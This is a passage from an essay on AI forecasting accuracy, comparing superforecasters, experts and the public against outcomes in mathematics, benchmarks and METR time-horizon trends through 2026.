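The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the olympiad scores 1.91 on the two-sided Brier scale, slightly worse than the 1.81 Jean-Pierre scored for giving AlphaGo a 5 percent chance.

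Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, but these errors are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. Better language models drove all four results, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would be wrong four times. The same people were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost about $7.50.

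Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such a rule. Extending a trend has worked in AI too, although Bostrom's projection for Go failed because the trend did not continue. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs in their 1995 textbook and correctly projected that a program would pass Kasparov in 1997.

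A later forecast about mathematics, like the forecasts of the Lee match, depended on whether forecasters believed Demis Hassabis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected regular forecasts from 339 experts. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median probability for 2030 was about 20 percent among both the experts and a group of superforecasters.

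Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, gave 40 percent. His biggest reason was that Hassabis had said in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland said in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he was really forecasting whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". He guessed that his colleagues had missed the statement or given it less weight.

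Hassabis's date was nearly right, though other companies did it first. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

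The panel's forecast has not officially failed, because the question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution. The institute does so only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. It took seven years to recognise the solution to the one problem solved earlier. Some of the 80 percent probability that the panel gave to "no" may therefore reflect doubt about the institute's timetable rather than about AI.

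Respondents to the 2016 survey underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. They did not expect it to have an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants until about 2050, or of routinely proving publishable theorems on its own until about 2059. A single proof produced with a mathematician involved is neither routine nor independent, but it is far beyond what they thought likely by 2026.

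### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over shorter periods. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress, forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. They were almost as close on a test of machine learning research.

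The forecasters' larger errors included both underestimates and overestimates. They expected models to score 62 percent on a set of cybersecurity tasks, but models reached 82. They also predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, when the true figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. They expected 88 percent, and the best model reached 80.9. They also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2 percent when only about 0.6 percent did.

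Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the following year and a half. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests reading "six months" in their statements as six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress, although critics at the time accused Todd of believing company hype.

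Of the best-known predictions by individuals, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, all for expecting too much of AI. They included the claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", so one would expect a high failure rate. Someone who looked only at these predictions would conclude that people overestimate AI, while the tournament results alone would suggest that people underestimate it.

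There is also evidence that crowds forecast AI reasonably well. Metaculus forecasts clearly beat simple baselines across 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions about dates or quantities. The tendency to underestimate AI therefore seems limited to some groups and some subjects, and strongest since 2022 and in mathematics and software.

### What a five-month-old test misses

The outsiders of 2016 had a five-month-old test and no good measure of how fast AlphaGo was improving. For software work there is now such a measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time on METR's largely software tasks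 at about 3.6 months. Over five months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

2^(5/3.6) ≈ 2.6.

The best public models had reached about 27 hours. At that rate, the best models five months earlier would have managed about ten. Someone testing one of those earlier models on tasks that take a person about 16 hours, or two working days, would have seen it fail more often than not. If they had assumed its successors would do the same, they would have been wrong.

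Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, this time at an 80 percent success rate. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Models had already made nearly all the progress that the panel expected for the year, with more than seven months left.

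The panel could have made a better forecast by extrapolating the existing trend. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated that the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80 percent horizon grew at the same pace, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to nearly six by the end of December. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, also underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts of 14 January for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

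These forecasters had much more to go on than outsiders had in February 2016, when AlphaGo's only published games against a professional were the five with Fan. METR tests models on many tasks, and companies release new models every few months, so a wrong estimate is soon corrected. The growth rate is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, which would put five months' growth between 2.4 and 2.9 times. The horizons are less certain, because a consistent error in the estimates of how long people take could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is nearly as much as five months of progress.

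A growth rate that has been steady can still change. Before the January revision, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. By November, the estimate was about 110 days. A forecaster who relied on the first estimate would have expected the horizon to grow only 1.9-fold in five months.

Outsiders also still depend on companies for the newest evidence. In 2016 only DeepMind could test the March version of AlphaGo. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Even with that access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much as DeepMind had been unsure how its internal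 ratings would hold up against Lee.

The AlphaGo match differs most clearly from METR's tasks in what a good result means. People were trying to predict whether AlphaGo would beat Lee at Go, and the result settled that question directly. METR's tasks are a proxy for the ability to do real work, and models do much better where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

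Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend in METR's chart. Someone who multiplied a five-month-old result by 2.6 would probably expect too much of AI in work of that kind.
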